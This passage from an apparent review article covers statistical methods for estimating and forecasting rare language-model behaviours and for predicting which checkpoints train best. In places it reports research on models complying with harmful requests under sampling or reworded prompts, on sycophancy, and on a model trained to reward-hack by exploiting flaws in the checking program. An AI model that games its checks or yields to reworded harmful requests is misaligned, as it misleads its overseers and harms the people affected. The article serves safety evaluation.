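where A and B measure how varied the set of possible models is at fine and coarse resolution. Unlike the KL divergence, this has no explicit dependence on the length of the answers. The proof relies on the fact that each training answer the model fails to cover adds at least about ln N to its training loss. A model that missed many of them would have a higher loss than the true distribution, so it could not be the best fit.

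The theorem assumes that the set of possible models contains the true distribution and that training finds the best fit, which ordinary gradient descent may not do. In a simplified model with fixed features, Chen and colleagues construct cases in which a single pass over the data gives worse coverage for longer answers. Rescaling each update by the size of its gradient removes this dependence on length.

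### Experiments on paths through graphs

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers that learned to write a path through a graph. The researchers generated the data using known rules, so they could calculate the target probabilities and measure Cov_N directly, which is rarely possible with human answers.

In one experiment, each graph had four valid paths, and a rule determined which one was the target. Ninety percent of the graphs followed one rule and 10 percent the opposite rule. The model could in principle tell from the graph which rule applied, but this was too hard to learn. As training continued, the KL divergence kept falling, but Cov_N improved at first and then got worse, as the model became better at the common type of graph and lost coverage of the rare one.

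As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose the model has narrowed the choice to two paths and gives each a probability of 0.5. Every target path is then twice as likely under the rule as under the model, so Cov_5 is zero, and the KL divergence is 0.69. If the model shifts to 0.9 for the common rule's path and 0.1 for the other, the KL divergence falls to 0.33. But on a tenth of the graphs, the target path is now 10 times as likely under the rule as under the model, so Cov_5 rises to 0.1.

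Across saved versions of the model, the coverage profile predicted pass@N about as well as KL divergence did for small N, and better for large N.

The other experiment varied the length of the paths, using graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94 percent of the graphs, only one path was possible. In 5 percent, half the layers had two possible continuations, and the correct one followed a rule that the model could not learn from the available data. In the remaining 1 percent, the target was a random choice among 16 paths. At the end of training, the KL divergence was roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the coverage profile did not depend on the number of layers.

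The difference comes from the hard 5 percent of graphs. If the model guesses at every fork, each fork adds ln 2 to the log-ratio, so 4 forks add 2.8 nats and 12 forks add 8.3. The KL divergence therefore grows with length. Cov_10 stays at about 5 percent because even a path with 4 forks is 16 times less likely under the model than under the expert, which exceeds the threshold of 10, so these graphs count as missed in both cases.

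These experiments show that coverage can worsen while loss falls. They used small models and artificial data designed to produce the effect, so they don't show how often it occurs in large language models.

### Choosing a checkpoint without knowing the target

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and have to decide which one to use for preference training. The usual choice is the one with the lowest held-out loss. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that looks for good coverage instead and doesn't need the target's probabilities:

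1. Score the same held-out expert answers with every checkpoint.
2. For each pair of checkpoints, count the share of answers that one makes at least N times as likely as the other does.
3. Give each checkpoint a penalty equal to the largest share by which any rival beats it in this way.
4. Choose the checkpoint with the smallest penalty.

Suppose there are ten answers and two checkpoints. Checkpoint A gives nine answers a log-probability of −10 and the last one −25. Checkpoint B gives the nine −12 and the last one −13. A has the lower held-out loss, averaging 11.5 per answer against 12.1 for B. But B makes the last answer far more than N = 100 times as likely as A does, so A gets a penalty of 10 percent. A makes each of the other nine only about 7 times as likely as B does, so B has no penalty and wins.

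In the experiment with two conflicting rules, the tournament chose checkpoints with better pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

The tournament also has a guarantee. In one version, for N = 100, the winner's Cov_1,000 is at most a constant times the sum of the lowest Cov_10 among the checkpoints, 0.1, and a sampling error. With 20 checkpoints, 1,000 answers and 95 percent confidence, the sampling error is about 0.006. The constant is unspecified, so the result shows how the error behaves but doesn't give a usable numerical limit. A more complex tournament removes the 0.1 by also sampling responses from the checkpoints, but it requires at least one checkpoint to be reasonably close to the target on every possible response.

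The simpler tournament assumes that the held-out answers are independent samples from the target distribution and that the prompts resemble those used later, but no checkpoint has to match that distribution. If one writer with an unusual style wrote the expert answers, the tournament will favor checkpoints that cover that style.

The tournament also doesn't measure absolute coverage. If every checkpoint gives an important answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰, they tie on that answer and none is penalized. The tournament can therefore help a developer decide which checkpoint to train, but the developer still has to estimate p(x) to find out how often that checkpoint shows the desired behavior.

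The coverage profile applies to whole responses, so it counts a correct answer as missed if the model gives the expert's reasoning low probability. Chen and colleagues suggest a version for final answers only, which is never worse than the original and can be much better. This version is sufficient for best-of-N when only the final answer matters. But to calculate the model's probability of a final answer, a developer has to average over the reasoning the model might produce, which still requires sampling.

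## How are probabilities too small to sample estimated?

Direct sampling is impractical when successes are very rare. On the fourth prompt of the running example, where p(x) is 0.00001, a developer would need to draw about 10 million responses to see 100 successes. The beta-binomial method can suggest how many prompts have such low probabilities, but it can't measure the probability for any one prompt. Statistical physics has methods for events this rare, and researchers have adapted several of them to language models.

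A behavior can be rare because the model seldom shows it on any given prompt, or because the model shows it reliably but only on a few unusual prompts. Suppose one model admits ignorance in one response out of 10,000 to every question, while another always admits ignorance on one question in 10,000 and never on the rest. Both have an average success probability of 0.0001. Enough sampling will produce a success from the first model on any question, but no amount will produce one from the second on a question where it never admits ignorance. The second model would also provide no learning signal for GRPO, because every group of responses would be all successes or all failures.

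### Sampling from a model that succeeds more often

For rare responses to one prompt, the main method is importance sampling. The developer draws responses from a different model, called the proposal, that shows the behavior more often, and then corrects for the difference. Write P for the model under study, Q for the proposal, and h(y) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other. Then

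p(x) = Σ P(y | x) h(y) = Σ Q(y | x) × [P(y | x)/Q(y | x)] × h(y),

where both sums run over all possible responses. The second sum is an average over responses from Q, so n samples from the proposal give the estimate

(1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ), with w(y) = P(y | x)/Q(y | x).

Each successful response y counts as w(y) successes instead of one. To find this weight, the developer runs both models on the response, subtracts its log-probability under Q from its log-probability under P, and exponentiates the difference. If a response has a log-probability of −150 under P and −142.4 under Q, its weight is e^(−7.6), or about 0.0005.

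Suppose 20 percent of the proposal's samples show the behavior, and the samples that show it have a mean weight of 0.0005. The estimate is then 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001. With 500 samples, the estimate uses about 100 successes, whereas 500 direct samples would contain 0.05 on average.

The estimate is right on average if the proposal gives some probability to every acceptable response the model can write. A single estimate tends to be further off when the weights vary more. If every success in the example had a weight of 0.0005, the standard error with 500 samples would be about 9 percent of the estimate. If instead one success in a hundred had a weight of 0.05 and the rest had weights close to zero, the mean weight would still be 0.0005, but 500 samples would contain only one of the high-weight successes on average. In 37 percent of cases they would contain none, and the estimate would be near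 zero.

The best proposal is the distribution of the model's own successful responses, written ν in the previous section. Every sample from ν would be a success with a weight of exactly p(x), so one sample would be enough to find p(x). But sampling from ν by discarding failures is as slow as counting successes directly, so developers instead look for a proposal that is close to ν and easy to sample from.

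Long responses make this harder because small differences between the two models accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of P/Q varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 500 tokens, reaching a given accuracy takes about 150 times as many successes as it would with equal weights. Over 5,000 tokens, the factor is more than 10²¹.

### How well it works on harmful replies

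Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling on models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. They first showed how much ordinary testing misses. For each of 313 harmful requests, they generated one response by always taking the most probable token, and then sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a harmful response:

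| Model | Single response | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Angell and colleagues used a version of the same model, shifted towards the behavior, as their proposal. A stronger shift produces more successes but also takes the proposal further from the original model, which makes the weights more uneven. They used a tenth of the requests to find the version closest to the ideal proposal, as measured by KL divergence. They also had the shifted model write only the beginning of a response and the original model write the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under this combined proposal as under the original model, so they cancel out of the weight.

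With 1,000 samples per request from the proposal distribution, most estimates agreed with the counts from 10,000 direct samples. Importance sampling matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001.

The direct counts are a weak check on the smallest estimates. Ten successes in 10,000 samples are compatible with any probability between about 0.0005 and 0.0018. If the true probability is 0.0001, 10,000 samples contain no successes 37 percent of the time. Angell and colleagues left requests without direct successes out of the comparison. Some of their estimates are far too small for them to check, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request.

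They also measured two unwanted behaviors on harmless questions: sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making up facts). For each behavior, they tested two of the models on 20 leading questions and used another language model as judge. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

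Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) extend such tests to much smaller probabilities. They build the proposal by changing the model's weights, using gradients to search for good changes. Their tests cover more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Each event has a reference probability from an independent estimate, so the comparison does not require a success among 10,000 direct samples.

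### When the proposal misses a kind of response

A model can often show the same behavior in several ways, and a proposal may favor a less likely one. Suppose the model solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.00009 and by a geometric argument with probability 0.00001, so p(x) is 0.0001. The proposal uses the geometric argument in 20 percent of responses but algebra in only one in 100,000.

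Out of 500 samples, about 100 are geometric solutions, each with a weight of 0.00005. There is a 99.5 percent chance that no sample uses algebra, in which case the estimate is about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. In the remaining cases, a single algebraic solution with a weight of 9 raises the estimate to about 0.018, or 180 times the true value. The average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every estimate is too low. A typical sample shows no sign of the error, because it contains many successes, all with the same weight.

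For *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, on solutions to programming problems that exploit flaws in the checking program. To estimate how often the model would cheat in ways it had not been trained on, the researchers took opening words of reasoning from another fine-tuned copy and let the model continue from there. They calculated the weight from the opening words alone. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 × 10⁻⁹, while direct sampling gave 0.00029, about 100,000 times as much. That direct rate is based on only two successes, but the estimates at the next two checkpoints were also hundreds to tens of thousands of times too low.

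The proposal's reasoning was about cheating, but early in training the model mostly cheated by accident. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning in 35 of the 56 successful exploits contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". The samples from the proposal therefore largely missed the most common way the model cheated.

One remedy is to mix several proposals. In the algebra example, a developer could draw half the samples from the existing proposal and half from one that solves the problem by algebra 20 percent of the time. Each method would then appear in about 10 percent of samples, with weights of about 0.0009 for algebra and 0.0001 for geometry, and the estimate would be close to 0.0001. This works only if the developer knows or discovers that the algebraic method exists.

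*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) combines such mixtures, an approach called umbrella sampling, with a different way of generating responses. This method starts from a complete response and repeatedly proposes an edit, which a random rule accepts or rejects. Over many steps, the text gains more of the property of interest. Angell and colleagues point out that the paper's experiments measure the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they don't test safety failures or problem solving.

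### Lower and upper bounds

Importance sampling weights a response only after the proposal has finished it. Sequential Monte Carlo also weights unfinished responses, so that sampling can concentrate on the promising ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed a version for language models:

1. Start K responses to the prompt and extend each by one token.
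2. Use a trained predictor to judge each unfinished response's prospects of success, and give it a weight that reflects how the latest token changed them. If a proposal wrote the token, multiply the weight by P/Q for that token.
3. Draw K responses from the current set in proportion to their weights. Promising ones may be copied several times, and poor ones tend to disappear.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete, using the judge's verdict instead of the prediction at the last step.
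5. Multiply together the average weights from all the steps.

Suppose success requires two unlikely choices, each with a probability of 0.01. Among 1,000 unfinished responses, about 10 make the first choice. After copying, nearly all 1,000 descend from those 10, and about 10 of the copies make the second choice. The estimate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, whereas 1,000 direct samples would contain only 0.1 successes on average. Because the final score comes from the judge, the estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor, though a poor predictor makes individual estimates less reliable.

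If an estimate of a probability is right on average, the average of its logarithm is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true probability. This is because taking logarithms before averaging can only lower the result, as with short answers scored over several chains of reasoning. With an accept-or-reject judge, the bound is useful only if every run finds a success, since a run without one gives an estimate of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

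For an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues need an exact sample from the target distribution, which here is ν. In the simplest version, with one response at a time, the bound follows from

E_ν[ln w(y)] = ln p(x) + KL(ν ‖ Q).

Since the KL divergence can't be negative, the average log-weight of the model's own successes is at least ln p(x), which gives an upper bound on p(x). In the algebra example, nine tenths of those successes use algebra and have a weight of 9. The upper bound is about 2.7, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1, but it shows that the proposal is missing something important. The lower and upper bounds are close together only if the sampling method reproduces ν well.

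Getting the exact sample is difficult because it takes about 10,000 draws on average when p(x) = 0.0001. An expert's solution can't replace it because the bound assumes a random draw from the model's own successes.

Later work uses lower bounds to train models that write prompts. The nonprofit lab Transluce uses the propensity bound (PRBO), which 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. The lab uses reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behavior in open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, the speaker explains that when a behavior was very rare, the agents received too few rewards to learn from. Sampling from a separate proposal model provides a smoother reward.

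A high bound for one of these prompts shows that the prompt brings out the behavior at least that often, but not how common such prompts are among the ones a developer plans to use.

### Estimating how common a triggering prompt is

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study rare prompts using models that always output the most probable next token. Because the response isn't random, they only need to estimate how often inputs lead to a particular token. The inputs are artificial, such as strings of random English words or pieces of Python code, with each token drawn independently.

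Researchers tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to produce most of the target tokens even once.

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods apply importance sampling to inputs. They make tokens that raise the target's score more likely to appear in the input, then reweight the results. These methods fail if they find no input that triggers the target, so Wu and Hilton also tried to extrapolate from the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output. They illustrate why this could help with a hypothetical model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash would be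 practically impossible, but the probability of that hash would be easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) is the better of the two extrapolation methods. It splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

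Importance sampling beat QLD, and both beat a constant guess. However, importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero, which makes Wu and Hilton's measure of error infinite. They avoided infinite errors by first adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who doesn't know the true probability could not make this adjustment.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

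Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, return to the same models and inputs with a new estimator and a new measure of error. The estimator is a form of adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Record the activations for many random inputs and fit a probability distribution to them.
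2. Draw a population of activations from that distribution. Score each by the target token's lead over its strongest competitor, which is negative for almost all of them.
3. Set a threshold that only the best part of the population reaches. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the copies by small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold, so that they spread out again.
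5. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero, where the target token becomes the output. Multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If a tenth of the samples survive each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹, although no round involved an event rarer than one in ten. The small steps are possible because activations are continuous, unlike text. However, some of the resulting activations may not correspond to any real input. The estimate also depends on how well the fitted distribution describes extreme activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit there.

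Their measure of error lets the user decide whether underestimates or overestimates matter more. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

Because of the factor in front, an estimate that is ten times too high gives about the same loss whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used for α = 1.5, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ as zero gives a loss of about 30, compared with about 3 for a tenfold error. The exponent α sets the balance between overestimates and underestimates. At 1.5 they are penalized equally, and at higher values underestimates are penalized more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula reduces to Wu and Hilton's measure.

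The best method depends on this choice:

| α | Loss if ten times too high | Loss if ten times too low | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Splitting with one or four layers; tied with QLD with two |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | QLD |

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which helps it when underestimates are heavily penalized. Splitting is more accurate on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and it takes more computation. The importance sampling methods frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens, a problem that Wu and Hilton's adjustment had partly hidden.

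Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that overestimates may be preferable when auditing for catastrophic failures. A developer planning preference training might instead prefer a method that underestimates, because overestimating the probability of a desired behavior could lead to an expensive run that never produces a success, while underestimating it might only lead to collecting some unnecessary demonstrations.

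The evidence comes from very small models, single-token outputs and random strings of tokens, so the ranking may not hold for real prompts and full responses. The true values are also uncertain for the smallest probabilities. A probability of 10⁻⁹ produces only about four successes in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48 percent.

### Forecasting the most susceptible prompt

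Real prompts combine both kinds of rarity, because the probability of success varies between prompts and is much higher for a few of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each prompt in a small set, then forecast the highest probability in a much larger set using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

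Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the high end. They fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to higher ones. This assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the top prompt's −ln p by the same factor.

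For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a success probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or two thirds of its earlier value. Applying the same ratio for another tenfold step gives 6.1, so the forecast probability for the best of 10,000 prompts is about 0.002. For the best of 100,000, it is about 0.017.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all combinations of set sizes, 72 percent were that close. Some of the misses must have been very large, because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method,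 which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The simpler method's errors were also more dangerous because 72 percent of its forecasts were too low, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. Jones and colleagues found that their method tends to overestimate slightly, and more so when it extrapolates further.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information. As with an expert's answer, this can be far lower than the probability of giving the information in any wording. In an experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 responses per prompt and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although the set was limited to 10,000 prompts.

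The forecast assumes that the small and large sets come from the same source, and it relies on only the ten highest-scoring prompts. It estimates the highest success probabilities, so it can help predict whether a large training set will contain any prompts on which the model already succeeds. It provides very little information about the hardest prompts, which mostly determine response coverage.

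Small changes in wording can change the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 0.19 under the most effective rewrite. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful replies more quickly.

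They then used estimates for 30 percent of the rewrites to predict how likely the other 70 percent were to contain a prompt above various risk levels, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because a random split leaves versions of almost every request in both groups.

### Testing the estimates as predictors of training

Researchers have tested these methods mainly by comparing their estimates with direct counts from larger samples, and mostly on unwanted outputs. The formulas apply equally to desired behavior, but a good proposal may be harder to find. A model that refuses harmful requests can probably still answer them, so a modest shift makes compliance common. But perhaps no modest shift would make a model solve a mathematics problem it almost always fails. A stronger model could serve as the proposal, but it may solve the problem so differently that the estimate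 misses most of the original model's solutions.

EleutherAI's experiment comes closest to testing whether importance sampling can predict the results of training. Besides estimating how often the model cheated, the researchers tried to predict which types of exploit it would eventually use in more than 10 percent of responses. For each type, they calculated how fast the importance sampling estimate rose over the first few checkpoints. They compared 6 cases in which the exploit later became common with 10 in which it did not.

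They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case from the first group ranks above one from the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The columns show results from two cut-off points early in training:

| What the researchers tracked | Earlier cut-off | Later cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate using reasoning from a copy of the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
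| Estimate using reasoning from an unrelated fine-tuned model | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Estimate using reasoning written by Claude on request | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The trend was informative even though the early estimates were far too low. The quality of the proposal mattered a great deal. Using the likelihood of example solutions was no better than guessing.

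EleutherAI cautions that the task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on other data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained to cheat from models that were not. The researchers also trained the model on example solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, so it did not have to produce the first successes itself. Their best proposal came from fine-tuning on the same types of exploit they wanted to predict, so the method requires knowing those types in advance. It also needs several checkpoints from the run, so it can provide an early warning during training but not a forecast from the reference model alone.

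## Which estimate best predicts results after training?

A developer might use these estimates to make three different predictions. Choosing which checkpoint to train requires ranking the candidates by how well they will do after training. Deciding whether a run is worth its cost requires a forecast of the final score, and choosing training prompts requires predicting which individual problems will improve. The same estimate can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

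Researchers usually judge rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They usually judge predicted scores by R², which is 1 minus the squared error of the predictions divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. Suppose a developer predicts that three checkpoints will reach 48, 50 and 52 percent after training, and they reach 40, 50 and 60. The rank correlation is 1, but R² is 0.36.

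### Fine-tuned versions of one model

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model that scores best after fine-tuning also scores best after RLVR. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on worked mathematics solutions, using many different recipes. For each recipe, they ran GRPO at least four times and kept the best result.

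The outcome was pass@1 averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2025 and AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. Before GRPO, the researchers measured three possible predictors on each fine-tuned model: pass@1, pass@64 (estimated from 256 samples per problem) and loss on examples held out from the fine-tuning data.

In one set of experiments, the researchers took all the fine-tuning examples from the same source but varied how many they used and how many times the model trained on each. In the other, they kept the training recipe fixed and varied the examples, using the shortest solutions, the longest, a random selection or a mixture.

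| What varied | Model (versions) | Measure | pass@1 | pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition | Llama (16) | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | | R² | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| | Mistral (10) | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| | | R² | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Choice of examples | Llama (17) | Rank correlation | 0.69 | 0.94 | – |
| | | R² | 0.58 | 0.92 | – |
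| | Mistral (12) | Rank correlation | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |
| | | R² | 0.73 | 0.98 | – |

Pass@64 beat pass@1 in every comparison. Its weakest result was an R² of 0.57 for the ten Mistral versions that differed in amount and repetition. Pass@64 ranked those versions nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but predicted their scores much less accurately. Held-out loss predicted the scores better, with an R² of 0.79. Averaging the two predictions raised R² to 0.94 for Llama, but for Mistral the average did worse than the loss alone.

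These figures come from small samples. By a standard approximation, a rank correlation of 0.92 among ten models has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.69 to 0.98, and one of 0.78 has an interval from about 0.30 to 0.95. The R² values are also unstable. Kang and colleagues calculated them by fitting a straight line to some of the versions, using it to predict the others, and repeating this for 100 random splits. The Mistral value of 0.57 had a spread of 0.32 across those splits. The advantage of pass@64 over pass@1 is more convincing than any single number because it appears in all four experiments.

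A developer can rank the versions without running GRPO on any of them, but forecasting a final score requires putting a few versions through the full GRPO run to fit the line. With only three such versions of Llama, the R² for pass@64 was already 0.80 in the first set of experiments and 0.89 in the second.

Held-out loss, the loss on unseen examples, works as a predictor here because it rises when a model overfits. Mistral's pass@1 kept improving for up to four passes over the same examples, but its post-GRPO score stopped improving after two. Held-out loss eventually rose as the repetition continued, indicating overfitting that was not visible in pass@1.

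Loss is not a fair way to compare versions trained on different datasets, so the second set of experiments does not report it. A model fine-tuned on short solutions gives low probability to long ones, so it has a high loss on them even if it solves just as many problems. Scoring each model on examples like its own training data would also be unfair, because short, formulaic solutions are easier to predict than long, varied ones. In both cases, the loss reflects differences between the datasets as well as between the models. Pass@64 avoids this problem because it depends only on whether answers are correct, whatever their style.

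The table leaves out Qwen3-4B-Base. Fine-tuning raised its score substantially, but most fine-tuned versions finished GRPO with scores close to one another or below that of the version without fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues present these runs as examples and give no correlations for them. The high correlations therefore come from the two models whose final scores clearly depended on fine-tuning. It remains unknown whether pass@64 would have helped predict the final scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, which mostly did not depend on fine-tuning.

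### When higher scores predict worse results

Other studies confirm that pass@1 can be a poor predictor of results after training. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compares five ways of using data without written reasoning to prepare a model for RLVR. The model prepared with one method had the lowest accuracy before RLVR, 27.5 percent, but the highest afterward, 61.1 percent. The other four started between 45.9 and 48.8 percent and gained only 3 to 10 points.

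In robotics, too, pass@k at large k adds information that pass@1 lacks. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports that, among checkpoints of a robot-control model with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k at large k did better after reinforcement learning. This pattern did not hold for much earlier checkpoints with lower pass@1. Which of those did better could depend on the task and the length of the training run.

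In a study of programming problems, pass@10 also pointed the wrong way. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 problems and saved checkpoints after between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data. They did this with three random seeds, which gave 15 checkpoints, and trained each one with 400 steps of GRPO. Besides pass@k, they measured the model's entropy over the first token of the response. The table gives averages over the three seeds, with correlations across all 15 checkpoints in the last row:

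| Passes over the data | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@64 | Entropy (nats) | Highest pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.932 | 0.227 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.901 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.907 | 0.156 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.171 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.897 | 0.120 | 0.481 |
| Rank correlation with outcome | −0.75 | −0.54 | 0.57 | 0.69 | |

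A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 or pass@10 would have picked the worst one. Longer fine-tuning made the model slightly more accurate but much less varied, so GRPO had less variation to learn from. The outcome in the table is pass@10, but pass@1 followed the same pattern in the runs that Aphale and Liu describe in detail. It stayed around 0.3 for the checkpoint with the least fine-tuning and fell to 0.02 for the one with the most.

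Aphale and Liu found a negative correlation for pass@1, whereas Kang and colleagues found positive ones. This is probably because Kang and colleagues' model versions differed in the amount of fine-tuning data as well as the length of fine-tuning, and more data can raise scores both before and after GRPO. Aphale and Liu varied only the length, which moved the two scores in opposite directions. In both studies, higher pass@64 went with better results after GRPO.

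Entropy did somewhat better than pass@64 (0.69 versus 0.57), but that difference is small for 15 checkpoints. Pass@64 also varied too little to distinguish the checkpoints well. It ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932, a difference of 1.4 problems on a 40-problem test.

The outcome is also uncertain because it is the highest of several evaluations with 20 samples per problem. When the researchers tested the trained models with 128 samples per problem, the gap between the least and most fine-tuned checkpoints shrank from 0.325 to 0.044, and the checkpoint fine-tuned for 1.9 passes did best. Across the five checkpoints, pass@1 and pass@10 each still have a rank correlation of −0.7 with the result, but the correlation for entropy drops to 0.5. In this evaluation, all five checkpoints had a lower pass@10 after GRPO than before.

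The reversal did not occur in a larger model. Four checkpoints of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, again with three seeds each, had a pass@10 between 0.84 and 0.89 after GRPO and ranked in the same order as before it. This shows that the reversal is not a general rule, but it is only weak evidence that pass@10 predicts well for that model, because the differences were small and four checkpoints would keep the same order by chance one time in 24.

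High entropy is not always a good sign either. Aphale and Liu repeated the longest fine-tuning with label smoothing, which trains the model to give some probability to every token in its vocabulary. This produced the highest entropy in the study and a pass@1 of 0.600, but pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 0.214. They argue that the added entropy was useless because it came from implausible tokens. This does not explain the high pass@1, and the test used only one seed. Still, it shows that entropy can be misleading when a change in the training method raises it artificially.

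### Checkpoints from pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO directly to checkpoints saved along the way. They compared pass@k before and after GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, for k up to 32. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before GRPO generally had higher pass@k after it. They show this in a graph but do not give a correlation, so the result is hard to compare with those for fine-tuned models.

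After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the model's per-attempt solve rate on GSM8K from about 2 percent to about 18 percent. But for some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the result depended on the random seed, and some runs did not improve at all. Bansal and colleagues report the runs that achieved non-trivial performance, so their comparison indicates how well a run is likely to perform if it succeeds, but not its chance of succeeding.

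Chess gave Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a cheaper way to study the same question. They pretrained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out analysis, and used GRPO to train them on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the loss on held-out human games predicted pass@1 on puzzles after a given amount of GRPO. They describe each training run by

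score = reference score + B × log₁₀(C/C_ref),

where C is the computation spent on GRPO and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. Every tenfold increase in computation therefore adds the same number of points, B. This number was itself larger for models with more pretraining, growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

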